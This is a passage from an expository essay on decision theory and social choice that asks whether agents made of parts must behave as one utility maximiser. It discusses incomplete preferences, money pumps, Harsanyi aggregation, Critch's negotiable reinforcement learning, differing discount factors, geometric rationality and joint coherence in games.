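Thornley's main reply is that Wentworth and Lorell considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent that follows Thornley's Caprice rule and foresees both swaps gives up its mushroom pizza without any contract, and ends up with either anchovy or pepperoni. It gains nothing by completing its preferences, and still has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two pizzas.

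A commenter objected that Caprice still permits mistakes when the second offer is uncertain. Suppose an agent could trade mushroom for anchovy, with an even chance of then getting pepperoni, but keeps the mushroom. Half the time it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, and otherwise it would have had anchovy, which it cannot compare with mushroom. The commenter concluded that keeping the mushroom is a dominated strategy.

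Thornley answered that this way of judging gambles leads in a circle. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy, and a coin decides what it gets:

1. Anchovy, whichever way the coin lands.
2. Anchovy with a slice missing on heads, and mushroom with a free drink on tails.
3. Mushroom, whichever way the coin lands.
4. Mushroom with a slice missing on heads, and anchovy with a free drink on tails.

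By the commenter's standard, the first gamble beats the second, the second beats the third, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first, so an agent that adopted the standard would have cyclic preferences. For example, the first beats the second because it gives a better pizza on heads, and the pizzas they give on tails cannot be compared.

The commenter then tried to design a money pump that charges an agent for the chance to complete its preferences. The attempt relied on the agent sometimes following a plan that Caprice rules out, and the commenter withdrew it.

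A weaker standard avoids the circularity and may be enough for Wentworth and Lorell. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent likes more. The pizza contract meets this standard because it replaces a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. The principle they reject would let an agent be indifferent to the contract, because the contract never gives the pair a pizza that both like more than the one they would otherwise have had. John and David don't need to settle this, since each can compare his own expected scores, but it matters for a single mind that has gaps in its preferences and no parts.

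Wentworth thinks that such a mind would commit itself to whatever its imaginary parts would agree on, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen replied that, under his theorems, no commitment would predictably leave the agent better off by its own preferences. Someone else suggested that this holds only because Petersen's rule already makes the agent trade as negotiating parts would. Petersen disagreed because there are always some options between which his rule lets the agent choose freely, and he would not expect that if two parts had negotiated a split.

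Even if nothing forces an agent to fill its gaps, it may not resist having them filled. Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences. Thornley accepts that this is a problem. An agent usually protects its preferences because changing them would lead it to make choices it now disprefers. Filling a gap need not have that effect, so a small push from outside might be enough to complete a composite system's preferences. Thornley planned to explore an argument by the philosopher Tim L. Williamson that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, and the possibility of training an agent to value its current pattern of preferences.

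### When the parts expect different offers

So far, John and David have agreed about the chances. Let p be the probability that John drops his veto and q the probability that David drops his. John still thinks that they will start with mushroom with probability 1/4, but David now thinks that the probability is only 1/20. David gains 2 points when John gives way and loses 1 when he gives way himself, and the reverse is true for John. Each expects to gain only if his own condition holds:

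- David: 2 × (1/20) × p > 1 × (19/20) × q, so q must be less than about 0.105p.
- John: 2 × (3/4) × q > 1 × (1/4) × p, so q must be more than about 0.167p.

No p and q satisfy both conditions. David expects to give up anchovy often and hardly ever get a concession in return, so he wants to give way less often than John can accept. They could still make a deal if they disagreed less, as long as David thought the chance of mushroom was above 1/13. If he thought mushroom was likelier than John did, a deal would be easier than if they agreed on its probability.

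Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a contract possible again. Suppose each man values a dollar at one point, however many dollars he has. If they start with mushroom, David pays John $1.50 to allow the swap to anchovy. If they start with anchovy, John pays David $1.50 to allow the swap to pepperoni. Each ends up half a point ahead either way, so their forecasts don't matter. They don't need a binding promise either, because each can pay when the other allows the swap. A pair that trades vetoes for cash will accept a swap exactly when it raises the sum of their scores, which is 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni.

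## Which disagreements stop efficient parts from adding up to one utility maximiser?

When the members of a pair sell their vetoes to each other for cash, the pair maximises the sum of their scores. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem makes this look like the normal result of cooperation.

The theorem applies when the whole and all its parts are coherent and use the same probabilities. If the whole also respects unanimity, meaning that it likes X at least as much as Y whenever every part does, then it must maximise a weighted sum of its parts' scores.

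Suppose option X scores 4 for part 1 and 0 for part 2, while option Y scores 0 and 6. A fair coin toss between them scores 2 and 3 on average. Because the whole satisfies the axioms, its score for the toss must be halfway between its scores for X and Y. The whole's score can also depend only on the parts' scores, because unanimity makes the whole indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part gives both the same score. Only a weighted sum of the parts' scores, plus a constant that affects no choice, meets both conditions for every lottery.

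The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If someone doubles all of part 1's scores and halves its weight, the whole chooses as before. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) describes a refinement that Philippe Mongin proved in 1994. If a rule must work for any scores the parts might have, and must rank two options only by how the parts score those two, then its weights stay the same whatever the parts want. If the rule also treats all parts alike, it adds up their scores.

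Harsanyi assumed that the whole was coherent, but if the parts have the same beliefs, efficiency alone gives nearly the same result. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy would make one part better off without making another worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who choose a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one player's expected score on each axis. Because the players can randomise between policies, the region of possible results includes the straight line between any two of its points. A straight line can therefore touch the region at any efficient point without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Every efficient policy thus maximises some weighted sum of the two scores, and a system that keeps to one such sum will never pay a fee to end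 up where it began.

### Different beliefs and different tastes

The couple with the joint account could protect themselves from the bookmaker by averaging their estimates of rain, because both wanted more money in the account. Averaging fails if their goals differ as well as their estimates.

Suppose both parts score a holiday at 1 and staying at home at 0, but part 1 scores a concert at 0.9 and part 2 scores it at 0.1. Part 1 assigns rain a probability of 0.8, and part 2 assigns it 0.4. The whole gives their scores equal weight.

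| Option | Part 1's score | Part 2's score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday if it rains, otherwise home | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Concert whatever the weather | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Concert if it rains, otherwise home | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The first row means the whole must give rain a probability of 0.6, and the second means it must score the concert at 0.5. A coherent whole would then have to score the last option at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But Harsanyi's reasoning also covers options that depend on the weather, so respecting unanimity requires a score of 0.38.

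If the whole keeps its score of 0.3 for the last option in the table, it will sometimes choose against the preferences of both its parts. Compare a coin toss between the holiday and that option with a lottery that gives a 47% chance of the holiday, a 40% chance of the concert and a 13% chance of staying at home. Part 1 scores the toss at 0.86 and the lottery at 0.83. Part 2 scores them at 0.52 and 0.51. Both parts prefer the toss, but the whole prefers the lottery, scoring it at 0.67 and the toss at 0.65.

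Changing the weights doesn't remove the mismatch in the last row unless one part gets all the weight. If part 1 has weight w, the mismatch is w × (1 − w) × (difference in probabilities) × (difference in scores for the concert), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08. When both parts have some weight, it disappears only if they agree about the weather or about the concert.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved the general result in 1989. If two Bayesians (agents who each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities) differ in both probabilities and utilities but agree on the order of at least one pair of outcomes, the only coherent wholes that respect their shared preferences are copies of one or the other. When the value of a prize may depend on what happens, the same researchers found only very restrictive conditions under which a compromise exists (Kadane,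 Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012, *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities*).

A whole that averages its parts' differing beliefs and tastes is coherent, so it is safe from money pumps. But it misses trades that every part would welcome. To make those trades, the parts have to let the whole be incoherent.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Critch worked out what an efficient policy looks like when the parts' beliefs differ. At each step, the system multiplies three numbers for each part:

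1. the part's starting weight;
2. the probability that the part would have given in advance to everything the system has since observed, given what the system did;
3. the score that the part now expects from an action, judged by its own beliefs.

It adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. A part therefore gains influence when events go as it predicted.

Suppose two parts start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. If the event happens, the weights become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it doesn't, they become 0.2 to 0.6, or 1 to 3. The system must then choose between an option worth 10 to part 1 and an option worth 15 to part 2, each worth nothing to the other part. It picks part 1's option if the event happened, because 2 × 10 is more than 15, and otherwise picks part 2's. Beforehand, part 1 expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 and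 part 2 expects 0.6 × 15 = 9. A lottery that ignored the event would have to pick part 1's option 80% of the time to give it 8, leaving part 2 with only 3.

In Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this second policy. It would split the cake if Alice's share of the weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

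The efficient robot is in effect settling a bet. Critch also describes it as a single expected utility maximiser that believes a hidden coin has already decided between two worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs about cakes are true and only her wishes count, and in the other the same goes for Bob. Each observation is then evidence about which world is real. The description works mathematically, but Critch calls the coin a fiction, and neither Alice nor Bob believes in it. The robot has no fixed utility function over actual cakes.

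An outsider can exploit such a robot if it abandons the shifted weights, but not if it keeps to them. Suppose it returned to equal weights whenever it learned something. Before the cake arrives, a trader offers to arrange for the winner of the colour bet to get everything, for a fee of 1 point each. Alice and Bob each expect 26 instead of 20, so the robot accepts. When the cake appears, the trader offers to cancel the arrangement for another point each. If the cake is red, Alice now has 29 and Bob has −1, a total of 28. Cancelling would leave them with 18 each, a total of 36, so the robot accepts again. Whatever the colour, Alice and Bob end up with 18 each instead of the 20 they would have had by splitting the cake without trading.

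A robot that follows the original agreement would refuse the second offer. With Alice's weight at nine times Bob's, the arrangement is worth 26 and the split is worth 18.

The agreement has to hold after Bob learns that he has lost. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. Giving each part a veto over changes would be enough, because the rest of an efficient plan is still efficient once both parts have updated their beliefs. No amendment can then please both of them, so the winner will block any change that the loser proposes.

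The weights can also shift a long way. Suppose the same two parts make a new forecast every week, at 0.8 and 0.4, and never revise their estimates. If the event happens in 16 weeks out of 20, the weights will be 65,536 to 81, or about 809 to 1. The system will then behave almost exactly like a single agent with part 1's beliefs and goals. Disagreement about facts may therefore make a composite system look more coherent over time, but only because one part has lost nearly all its influence.

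Critch's result assumes that each part knows what the others believe and has chosen not to change its mind. He acknowledges that real parts might have private information worth trading, or reasons to misreport what they believe and want.

### Different degrees of patience

Parts that agree about every fact can still disagree about how long to wait. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a payment keeps for each period of delay. Suppose one part has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5, they share every payment, and the whole gives them equal weight.

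In period zero, the pair must choose between 0.73 in period one and 1 in period two. The later payment is worth 0.81 to the patient part and 0.25 to the impatient one, for an average of 0.53. The earlier one is worth 0.657 and 0.365, for an average of 0.511, so the pair plans to wait. In period one, the 0.73 is available immediately, so it is worth 0.73 to both. The later payment is now one period away and is worth 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the weights are equal again, the pair takes the 0.73.

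Neither part has changed its mind. The patient one always wanted to wait and the impatient one never did.

Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem extends beyond adding up scores. When the parts differ in patience and consume the same stream of payments, any collective utility function that respects unanimity is either inconsistent over time or a copy of one part's. The proof uses a theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, under which a time-consistent whole must have a single constant discount factor. If that factor isn't one of the parts' own, there are two payment streams that all the parts rank one way and the whole ranks the other way.

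One of Jackson and Yariv's examples shows that averaging the parts' discount factors can lead to a choice that every part opposes. One part cares only about the present, so its discount factor is 0, and another doesn't mind waiting, so its factor is 1. A planner uses the average, 0.5, to choose between payments of 1, 1 and 1 over three periods and payments of 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. Both parts prefer the second stream, the first part because it starts with 1.1 instead of 1, and the other because it adds up to 3.1 instead of 3. The planner scores the streams at 1.75 and 1.7, so it picks the first stream.

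A whole that adds up its parts' scores always errs by being more patient about the distant future than about today. Its impatient parts hardly care about distant payments, so the patient ones settle those choices. If the parts' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total weight on the payment in period t is 1/t, counting today as period 1. This is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern researchers often use to describe individual people. Jackson and Yariv cite a 1992 experiment in which most people preferred $100 today to $200 in two years, but preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. They suggest that a person might choose this way because of several competing motives, though the pattern alone can't show that a person has parts.

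People who choose for groups behave similarly. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked subjects to choose for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Roughly a third seemed simply to add up the others' scores, while the rest also seemed to care how the benefits were distributed.

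A trader can money-pump a pair that resets its weights. Suppose the pair starts with the right to 0.73 in period one. The trader offers to swap this for 1 in period two, for a fee of 0.01. The pair accepts because it values the new right at 0.52 after the fee and the old one at 0.511. In period one, the trader offers to swap back for another 0.01. The pair accepts because it now values 0.73 at 0.72 after the fee and the right to 1 in period two at only 0.7. It ends up with the 0.73 it started with, having paid the fee twice.

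If the pair foresees the second swap, it will refuse the first. But the trader can then offer the first swap for free and charge 0.01 today for a guarantee that he will refuse to swap back. The pair pays, since the guarantee gets it 0.52 instead of 0.511. It could have had 0.53 by making the first swap and not swapping back, so it has paid for something it could have had for nothing, like the professor in the Upfront Money Pump.

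The pair can avoid the problem by committing at the start, if it can do so without loss. It only needs to commit to multiplying each part's weight by that part's discount factor every period, without fixing every future choice. In period one, the weights are then 9 to 5 in favour of the patient part, so waiting is worth about 0.76 and the pair refuses the 0.73. After ten periods the ratio is about 357 to 1. As with forecasts, requiring everyone's consent for changes would be enough to protect the plan, because the patient part would veto the swap back.

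Some economists make a related objection to the theorem. They say it combines consistency over time with a separate requirement, that the whole must judge a delay of a given length the same way whenever it chooses. A pair that remembers when it made its agreement violates the second requirement and still carries out its plans. This objection seems right, and it narrows the result. If the parts differ in patience, the whole can't be a single agent whose tastes never change, but it doesn't have to waste money if its parts can bind themselves.

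### A preference for tossing a coin

Suppose two parts share a concert ticket that only one of them can use, and each assigns it a utility of 1. Many people would toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, because a whole that strictly prefers the toss to giving either part the ticket violates Independence.

Suppose the whole likes giving the ticket to part 1 at least as much as giving it to part 2. If we mix a one-in-two chance of giving it to part 1 into both options, the first still gives part 1 the ticket for certain, and the second becomes a coin toss. Independence implies that mixing doesn't change the order, so the whole must like the certain option at least as much as the toss. A weighted-sum maximiser may toss a coin to break a tie, but it will stop if one part's ticket comes with a free drink, because the options are no longer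 tied.

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant thinks the whole system should keep its preference for tossing and give up the axiom. Under his geometric rationality, a system calculates each part's expected score and takes the geometric average of those scores. For two parts with equal weight, this is the square root of the product of their scores. Giving the ticket to either part scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and a toss scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

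His main example is a married couple choosing where to live. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's score | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob's score | 1 | 5 | 10 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the products are 6 and 15, and they choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. They will certainly go if he gets it, and they must choose a fallback in case he doesn't. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 3 and Bob expects 9, for a product of 27. With Atlanta, Alice expects 3.6 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 29.5. So they choose Atlanta, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their choice.

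Either choice is efficient, and a weighted sum could produce either one. But the weight on Alice would have to be below 4/7 to produce Boston when there is no job, and above 4/7 to produce Atlanta as the fallback. No single weight meets both conditions, so the couple behaves like a utility maximiser within each plan but not across plans.

One objection is that a trader can charge the couple for changing its mind. Suppose the job falls through and the trader offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny each. If they now compare only the two cities, they will pay. But they could have had Boston as the fallback from the start for free, and both of them would have expected that to be better than the choices they made.

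The ticket makes the problem worse, because once part 1 has won the toss, the whole again compares a certain winner with a fresh toss and prefers the toss. If each new toss costs both parts 0.01, the whole pays every time one is offered, yet each part's chance of getting the ticket is still one half, as it was with the first toss. A whole that knows when the offers will end does better, because it sees that only the last toss matters and refuses the others. It still pays for that last toss, though the first was free and just as fair.

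Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't take the trader's offer. They chose a policy for every outcome, and Bob's chance of California was part of the deal even though he didn't get the job. He calls this being updateless, meaning that the couple doesn't act as if the worlds in which Bob got the job had never been possible. He even says that a couple who had never discussed what to do without California should follow the policy they would have chosen if they had discussed it.

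A commenter replied that Bob would still rather live in Boston, and that a promise to Alice only adds the cost of breaking it. This seems right about Bob, but it doesn't show that a trader can exploit the couple. Alice wants Atlanta, so the trader gets nothing if both must agree to a change. In the ticket case, part 1 would veto another toss for the same reason. The harder case is a whole with no members who can object, such as a program that recalculates its geometric average at every step. Such a program will pay unless it keeps a record of the earlier chances.

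The same commenter also thought that Bob could simply compensate Alice for moving to Boston, and that this kind of insurance would leave both better off. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards. He chose the example of deciding where to spend a lifetime because he doubted that compensation would work there. The violation of Independence therefore arises only when the parts can't compensate each other efficiently. Someone else suggested treating "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta with no job in prospect" as different outcomes, which restores a utility function but makes it depend on what might have happened.

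Gaps in the parts' own preferences can also stop them from adding up to one utility maximiser. Danan proved that if the parts may be unable to compare some options, no rule for combining their preferences can give the whole both Completeness and Independence while respecting unanimous indifference and ranking two options only by how the parts score those two. One way to keep Completeness is to judge each option by whichever set of weights makes it look worst. If any weights are allowed, this amounts to using the expected score of the part that does worst, so the coin toss again beats choosing a winner for certain. Danan also suggests a two-stage process, in which the whole first follows a ranking that satisfies Independence but has gaps, and uses a complete but less coherent ranking only to fill them.

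Parts with conflicting goals can sometimes choose between them by a fair coin toss and still form one utility maximiser, if they toss the coin before they merge. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, imagined two AI systems, one that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants at least 60% turned into staples. If they merge into one system that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed. The system with the less likely goal will foresee this and refuse to merge. A commenter proposed that they hand over their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and then build a new system that wants only paperclips or only staples, depending on the result. The new system has an ordinary utility function, so it has no reason to give anything up for another toss.

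## If no outsider can profit from a set of agents, must they act as one?

Wei Dai's paperclip and staple systems become one agent because they agree to build one. A group might also come to act as one agent without agreeing to, if its disunity always gave some outsider a way to profit and its members kept removing those opportunities.

Suppose a person names the bets she would accept, and an opponent can combine them in any amounts. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a sure profit for the opponent is impossible if and only if there is some set of probabilities under which none of her bets has a negative expected value. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extended this result to several people playing a game, meaning any situation where each person's payoff depends on what all of them do. They call the extended condition joint coherence.

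### Bets that a choice reveals

Nau and McCardle infer the bets from what the players do. If a player chooses strategy j over strategy k, he presumably expects j to pay at least as well. He should then accept a small side bet that counts only if he plays j and pays him what j earns minus what k would have earned if the others had made the same choices.

An observer who knows everyone's payoffs can place these bets with any of the players, in any amounts, but she has to fix the amounts before she knows what anyone will do. Nau and McCardle imagine that she leaves each player a sealed envelope for each of his strategies, and that he opens only the one for the strategy he plays. They assume that payoffs are in money and that players care only about the average amount. Because the observer doesn't mind which player pays her, she can treat them all as one opponent.

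An outcome of the game is jointly coherent unless the observer can choose bets that earn her a profit at that outcome and never lose her money, whatever the players do.

Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who cooperates reveals that he would accept a bet in which he loses 2 if the other cooperates (3 − 5 = −2) and loses 1 if the other defects (0 − 1 = −1). The observer makes this bet with both players, and it applies to each player only if he cooperates.

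| Outcome | Players' payoffs | Observer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 4 |
| Only one cooperates | 0 and 5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0 |

A defector's bet would pay the defector either 2 or 1, so the observer would not take it. Mutual defection is therefore the only outcome from which the observer cannot profit. The slides *Coherent Cooperation* work through a version with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and describe players who do anything other than both defect as "collectively willing to throw money away".

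A single chooser acting for both players would reject mutual defection, the only outcome that passes. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 instead of 1, so it beats mutual defection on any weighted sum of their scores. With equal weights, it also beats the other two outcomes.

Players who lose money to the observer can still do better than players who don't. If she bets a tenth of a unit with each cooperator, they each lose 0.2 and keep 2.8, while two defectors lose nothing and get 1. The cooperators would do best to keep cooperating and turn down the bets. Nau and McCardle's framework leaves out this option because it treats a player's choice as consent to the bet.

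That seems reasonable for a player who thinks his choice has no bearing on the other's, since defecting would have earned him more either way. It is less reasonable for someone who is keeping a promise, or who expects the other player to choose as he does. *A case for cooperation*, a LessWrong post, considers prisoners who are clones. A clone would compare the 3 he gets if both cooperate with the 1 he gets if both defect, not with the 5 he would get by defecting alone. He would refuse a bet that holds the other clone's choice fixed while varying his own.

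### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator picks a combination of strategies at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only his own strategy. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from his instructions while the others follow theirs. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone, is also a correlated equilibrium.

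*Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) describes a couple choosing where to spend an evening. The man prefers boxing and the woman prefers ballet, but both would rather go somewhere together. If they toss a coin to decide, each expects the other to go to the chosen event, so neither wants to go elsewhere. Following the coin is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because their choices depend on the same coin.

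Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability. In a correlated equilibrium, the following holds for every player i and every pair of his strategies j and k:

Σ π(j, s) × [uᵢ(j, s) − uᵢ(k, s)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over every combination s of strategies that the other players might choose. π(j, s) is the probability that player i plays j while the others play s, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The term in square brackets is what the side bet pays player i. The formula therefore requires that no bet a player reveals has a negative expected value under π.

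Half of the proof follows directly. Suppose π meets this requirement and gives some outcome d a positive probability. Then every bet, and every combination of bets, has an expected value of at least zero for the players. A combination that never lost the observer money and paid her at d would have a negative expected value for the players, so she has no such combination.

The other half uses linear duality, a family of results about systems of linear inequalities. By one of these results, there is either a set of stakes that earns the observer a riskless profit at d or a set of probabilities that meets the requirement and gives d a positive probability, but not both. So if she cannot profit at d, the probabilities must exist.

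At least one outcome always passes. Suppose the observer showed a player her stakes. He could shift probability from strategy j to strategy k in proportion to her stake on j against k, and continue until each strategy gained as much probability as it lost. His bets would then average zero whatever the others did. If every player did this, the observer would break even on average, so she cannot have stakes that win at every outcome.

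Jointly coherent players must choose as if they all started with the same probabilities for what the group would do. Aumann had assumed this, whereas Nau and McCardle derive it from joint coherence. But each player still has a separate payoff function, and nothing in the proof merges these functions into a common goal.

### Too strict and too lax

The shared probabilities matter in games where each player hopes to outguess the other. Nau and McCardle take the following example from the economist Douglas Bernheim. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

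| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The row player might choose Top because he expects Right, and expect Right because he thinks the column player expects Bottom, and so on in a circle. Neither player is exposed to a sure loss on his own. But the observer can bet one unit on each alternative to Top, Bottom, Left and Right. At Top and Left, for example, she wins 5 and 7 from the row player and loses 2 and 7 to the column player, for a profit of 3. She makes 3 whenever both players avoid the middle options, 1 when only one does, and nothing when they play Middle and Centre.

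Group-level pressure does constrain the parts here, because it rules out beliefs that no bookmaker could exploit in either player alone. Yet the players' payoffs add up to 6 at Middle and Centre and to 7 at every other outcome. Both would do better on average, expecting 3.5 each, if a coin toss committed them to either Top and Left or Top and Right.

The test rules out no outcome for the couple with different tastes. Suppose each scores 2 for attending their own favourite event together, 1 for attending the other event together and 0 for going separately. In one equilibrium, each independently goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. All four outcomes can happen in that equilibrium, so all four pass, including the one in which he watches boxing alone and she watches ballet alone.

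Players can sometimes do much better by keeping secrets from one another. In a three-player game that Nau and McCardle adapt from Aumann, every Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. Suppose two of the players agree on one of two joint plans without telling the third which they chose. If the third player takes his safe option, everyone gets 2. If he guesses the plan instead, he gets 3 when he is right and 0 when he is wrong, so he has no reason to guess as long as he thinks each plan has at least a one-in-three chance. If he learned the plan, he would exploit it, one of the other two would then want to change strategy, and all three could end up with 1 again.

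Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick (2026), in *In Search of Lost Correlation*, give the observer less information. She knows how often each player takes each action, but not which actions occur together. She sells the players advice to switch actions, and the players can pay each other so that everyone gains from accepting. The paper proves that she cannot expect a profit if and only if the frequencies could come from some correlated equilibrium.

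In one of their examples, two players get 9 each if both choose a good option, 1 each if both choose a poor one, and nothing if their choices differ. The first player picks each option half the time, and the second picks the poor option three quarters of the time. The observer charges the second player 9 for advice to switch whenever he is about to pick the poor option, and pays the first player 10 whenever he picks the poor option. On average she takes in 6.75 and pays out 5.

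These side payments don't sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they only help the players accept the observer's advice, and she can still sell each cooperator advice to defect. To prevent that, the players would need to be able to pay each other for cooperating.

### Why markets give a different answer

In markets, the absence of exploitation seems to imply much more. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, consider an economy in which people hold goods and money and declare which trades they would accept. Suppose Ann would pay up to $3 for another jar of honey, and Bob would sell one of his for as little as $1. A trader can buy Bob's jar for $1.10 and sell it to Ann for $2.90, making $1.80 and leaving Ann and Bob each 10 cents better off.

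If no trader can find a profit like this, the goods are distributed efficiently, as far as we can tell from the declared trades. Nau and McCardle prove, again by linear duality, that no such profit exists exactly when there is a competitive equilibrium, meaning each good has a price such that nobody values another unit above that price and everyone who holds the good values it at exactly that price. The theorem doesn't require preferences to be complete or transitive.

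So the same kind of condition selects an efficient result in the honey market and an inefficient one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tradable money does not explain the difference, because the players in the dilemma also bet in money. Public knowledge doesn't explain it either, because the observer needs to know the players' payoffs just as the trader needs to know what Ann and Bob would accept, and both will miss profits if people keep their preferences private.

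The cases differ because Bob can sell Ann the honey, but neither player in the dilemma can buy the cooperation they want from the other. The observer deals only in comparisons between a player's own strategies. The players could change this by signing an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects must pay the other 3.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 3 | 3 |
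| Payoff from defecting | 2 | 1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. But a defector now reveals that he would accept a bet paying him 2 − 3 = −1 or 1 − 3 = −2, so the observer can profit from anyone who defects. Mutual defection therefore fails the test of whether an outsider can profit, while mutual cooperation passes. A broker who could bind both players could also profit from the inefficiency in the original game. Each player would gain 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the broker could charge each nearly that much.

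*Collective Arbitrage and the Value of Cooperation* shows how the deals agents can enforce determine whether a no-profit condition applies to each agent separately or to the group as a whole. In it, Biagini, Doldi and colleagues (2024) study investors who each have access to only some markets but can make binding agreements to exchange money later. Suppose one investor can arrange, at no initial cost, to lose $5 if some event happens and gain $5 if it doesn't. Another can arrange to gain $10 if it happens and lose $2 if it doesn't. Each could lose money alone, but not if the second agrees to pay $5 to the first when the event happens, and the first agrees to pay $2 to the second when it doesn't. The first then ends up with $0 if the event happens and $3 if it doesn't, while the second ends up with $5 or $0.

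Biagini and colleagues proved that investors who can agree to any exchange that sums to zero can make a riskless profit together exactly when a single investor with access to every market could. If they can exchange only amounts fixed in advance, they can make one exactly when at least one of them could alone. Other limits on exchange generally give conditions between these two. Biagini and colleagues mention that a financial company might force its trading desks to cooperate. If the desks can make any deal with each other, the company is therefore under pressure as a whole, but if it keeps them apart, the pressure applies only to each desk separately.

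### Shared prices without a shared goal

Even with unrestricted trade, the members of a market end up agreeing on prices but not sharing a utility function. Suppose the couple who disagree about rain, the husband at 70% and the wife at 40%, have separate accounts of $100 each, and the value each places on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money they have. They will bet with each other until both would pay 55 cents for a claim to $1 if it rains. By then the husband has about $127 if it rains and $67 if it doesn't, and the wife has about $73 and $133.

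A bookmaker who offers them small bets can no longer profit from their disagreement, because both now name the same price. But neither has changed their mind about the weather. The husband values an extra dollar if it rains at only 55 cents because he would already be richer in that case.

Economists call such prices risk-neutral probabilities. They combine how likely a person thinks an event is with how much that person would value extra money if it happened. Nau notes that the resulting distribution behaves like the beliefs of one representative investor, but is neither anyone's opinion nor the average opinion. Nau and McCardle compare it to temperature, because objects in contact reach the same temperature but remain separate objects.

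The common price also depends on how the money is divided. If the husband had started with $300 and the wife with $100, they would have settled on 62.5 cents. Wealth is a hidden part of the market's state, as it was in the example of Alice and Bob's peppers and mushrooms, so a large transfer between members can change which bets the market accepts. The price is a guide only to small trades from the current position, whereas a fixed utility function would have to cover large ones too.

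Nau, in *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*, finds that when risk-averse players in a game publicly accept small side bets and leave an outsider no riskless profit, their expected payoffs are Pareto efficient. The result presumably concerns how they share risk. It cannot mean that they would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

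However, a market can be more complete than its members. Suppose one trader will buy a claim at 40 cents and sell it at 55, with no firm value in between, and another will buy at 55 and sell at 70. Each has a preferential gap, but only 55 cents is consistent with both, so the pair has an exact price that neither has alone. The veto committee, by contrast, can be less complete than its members, because an outsider has to get all of them to agree at once instead of dealing with one at a time.

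### Do markets make their members rational?

Nau and McCardle go further, arguing that people aren't born with the consistent probabilities and utilities that economists attribute to them, but pick up decision rules by imitation and adaptation. Traders who profit from inconsistency put pressure on everyone else, so rationality "rubs off on the agent". On this view, coherence is first a property of the market, and its members only come to look coherent by taking part in it.

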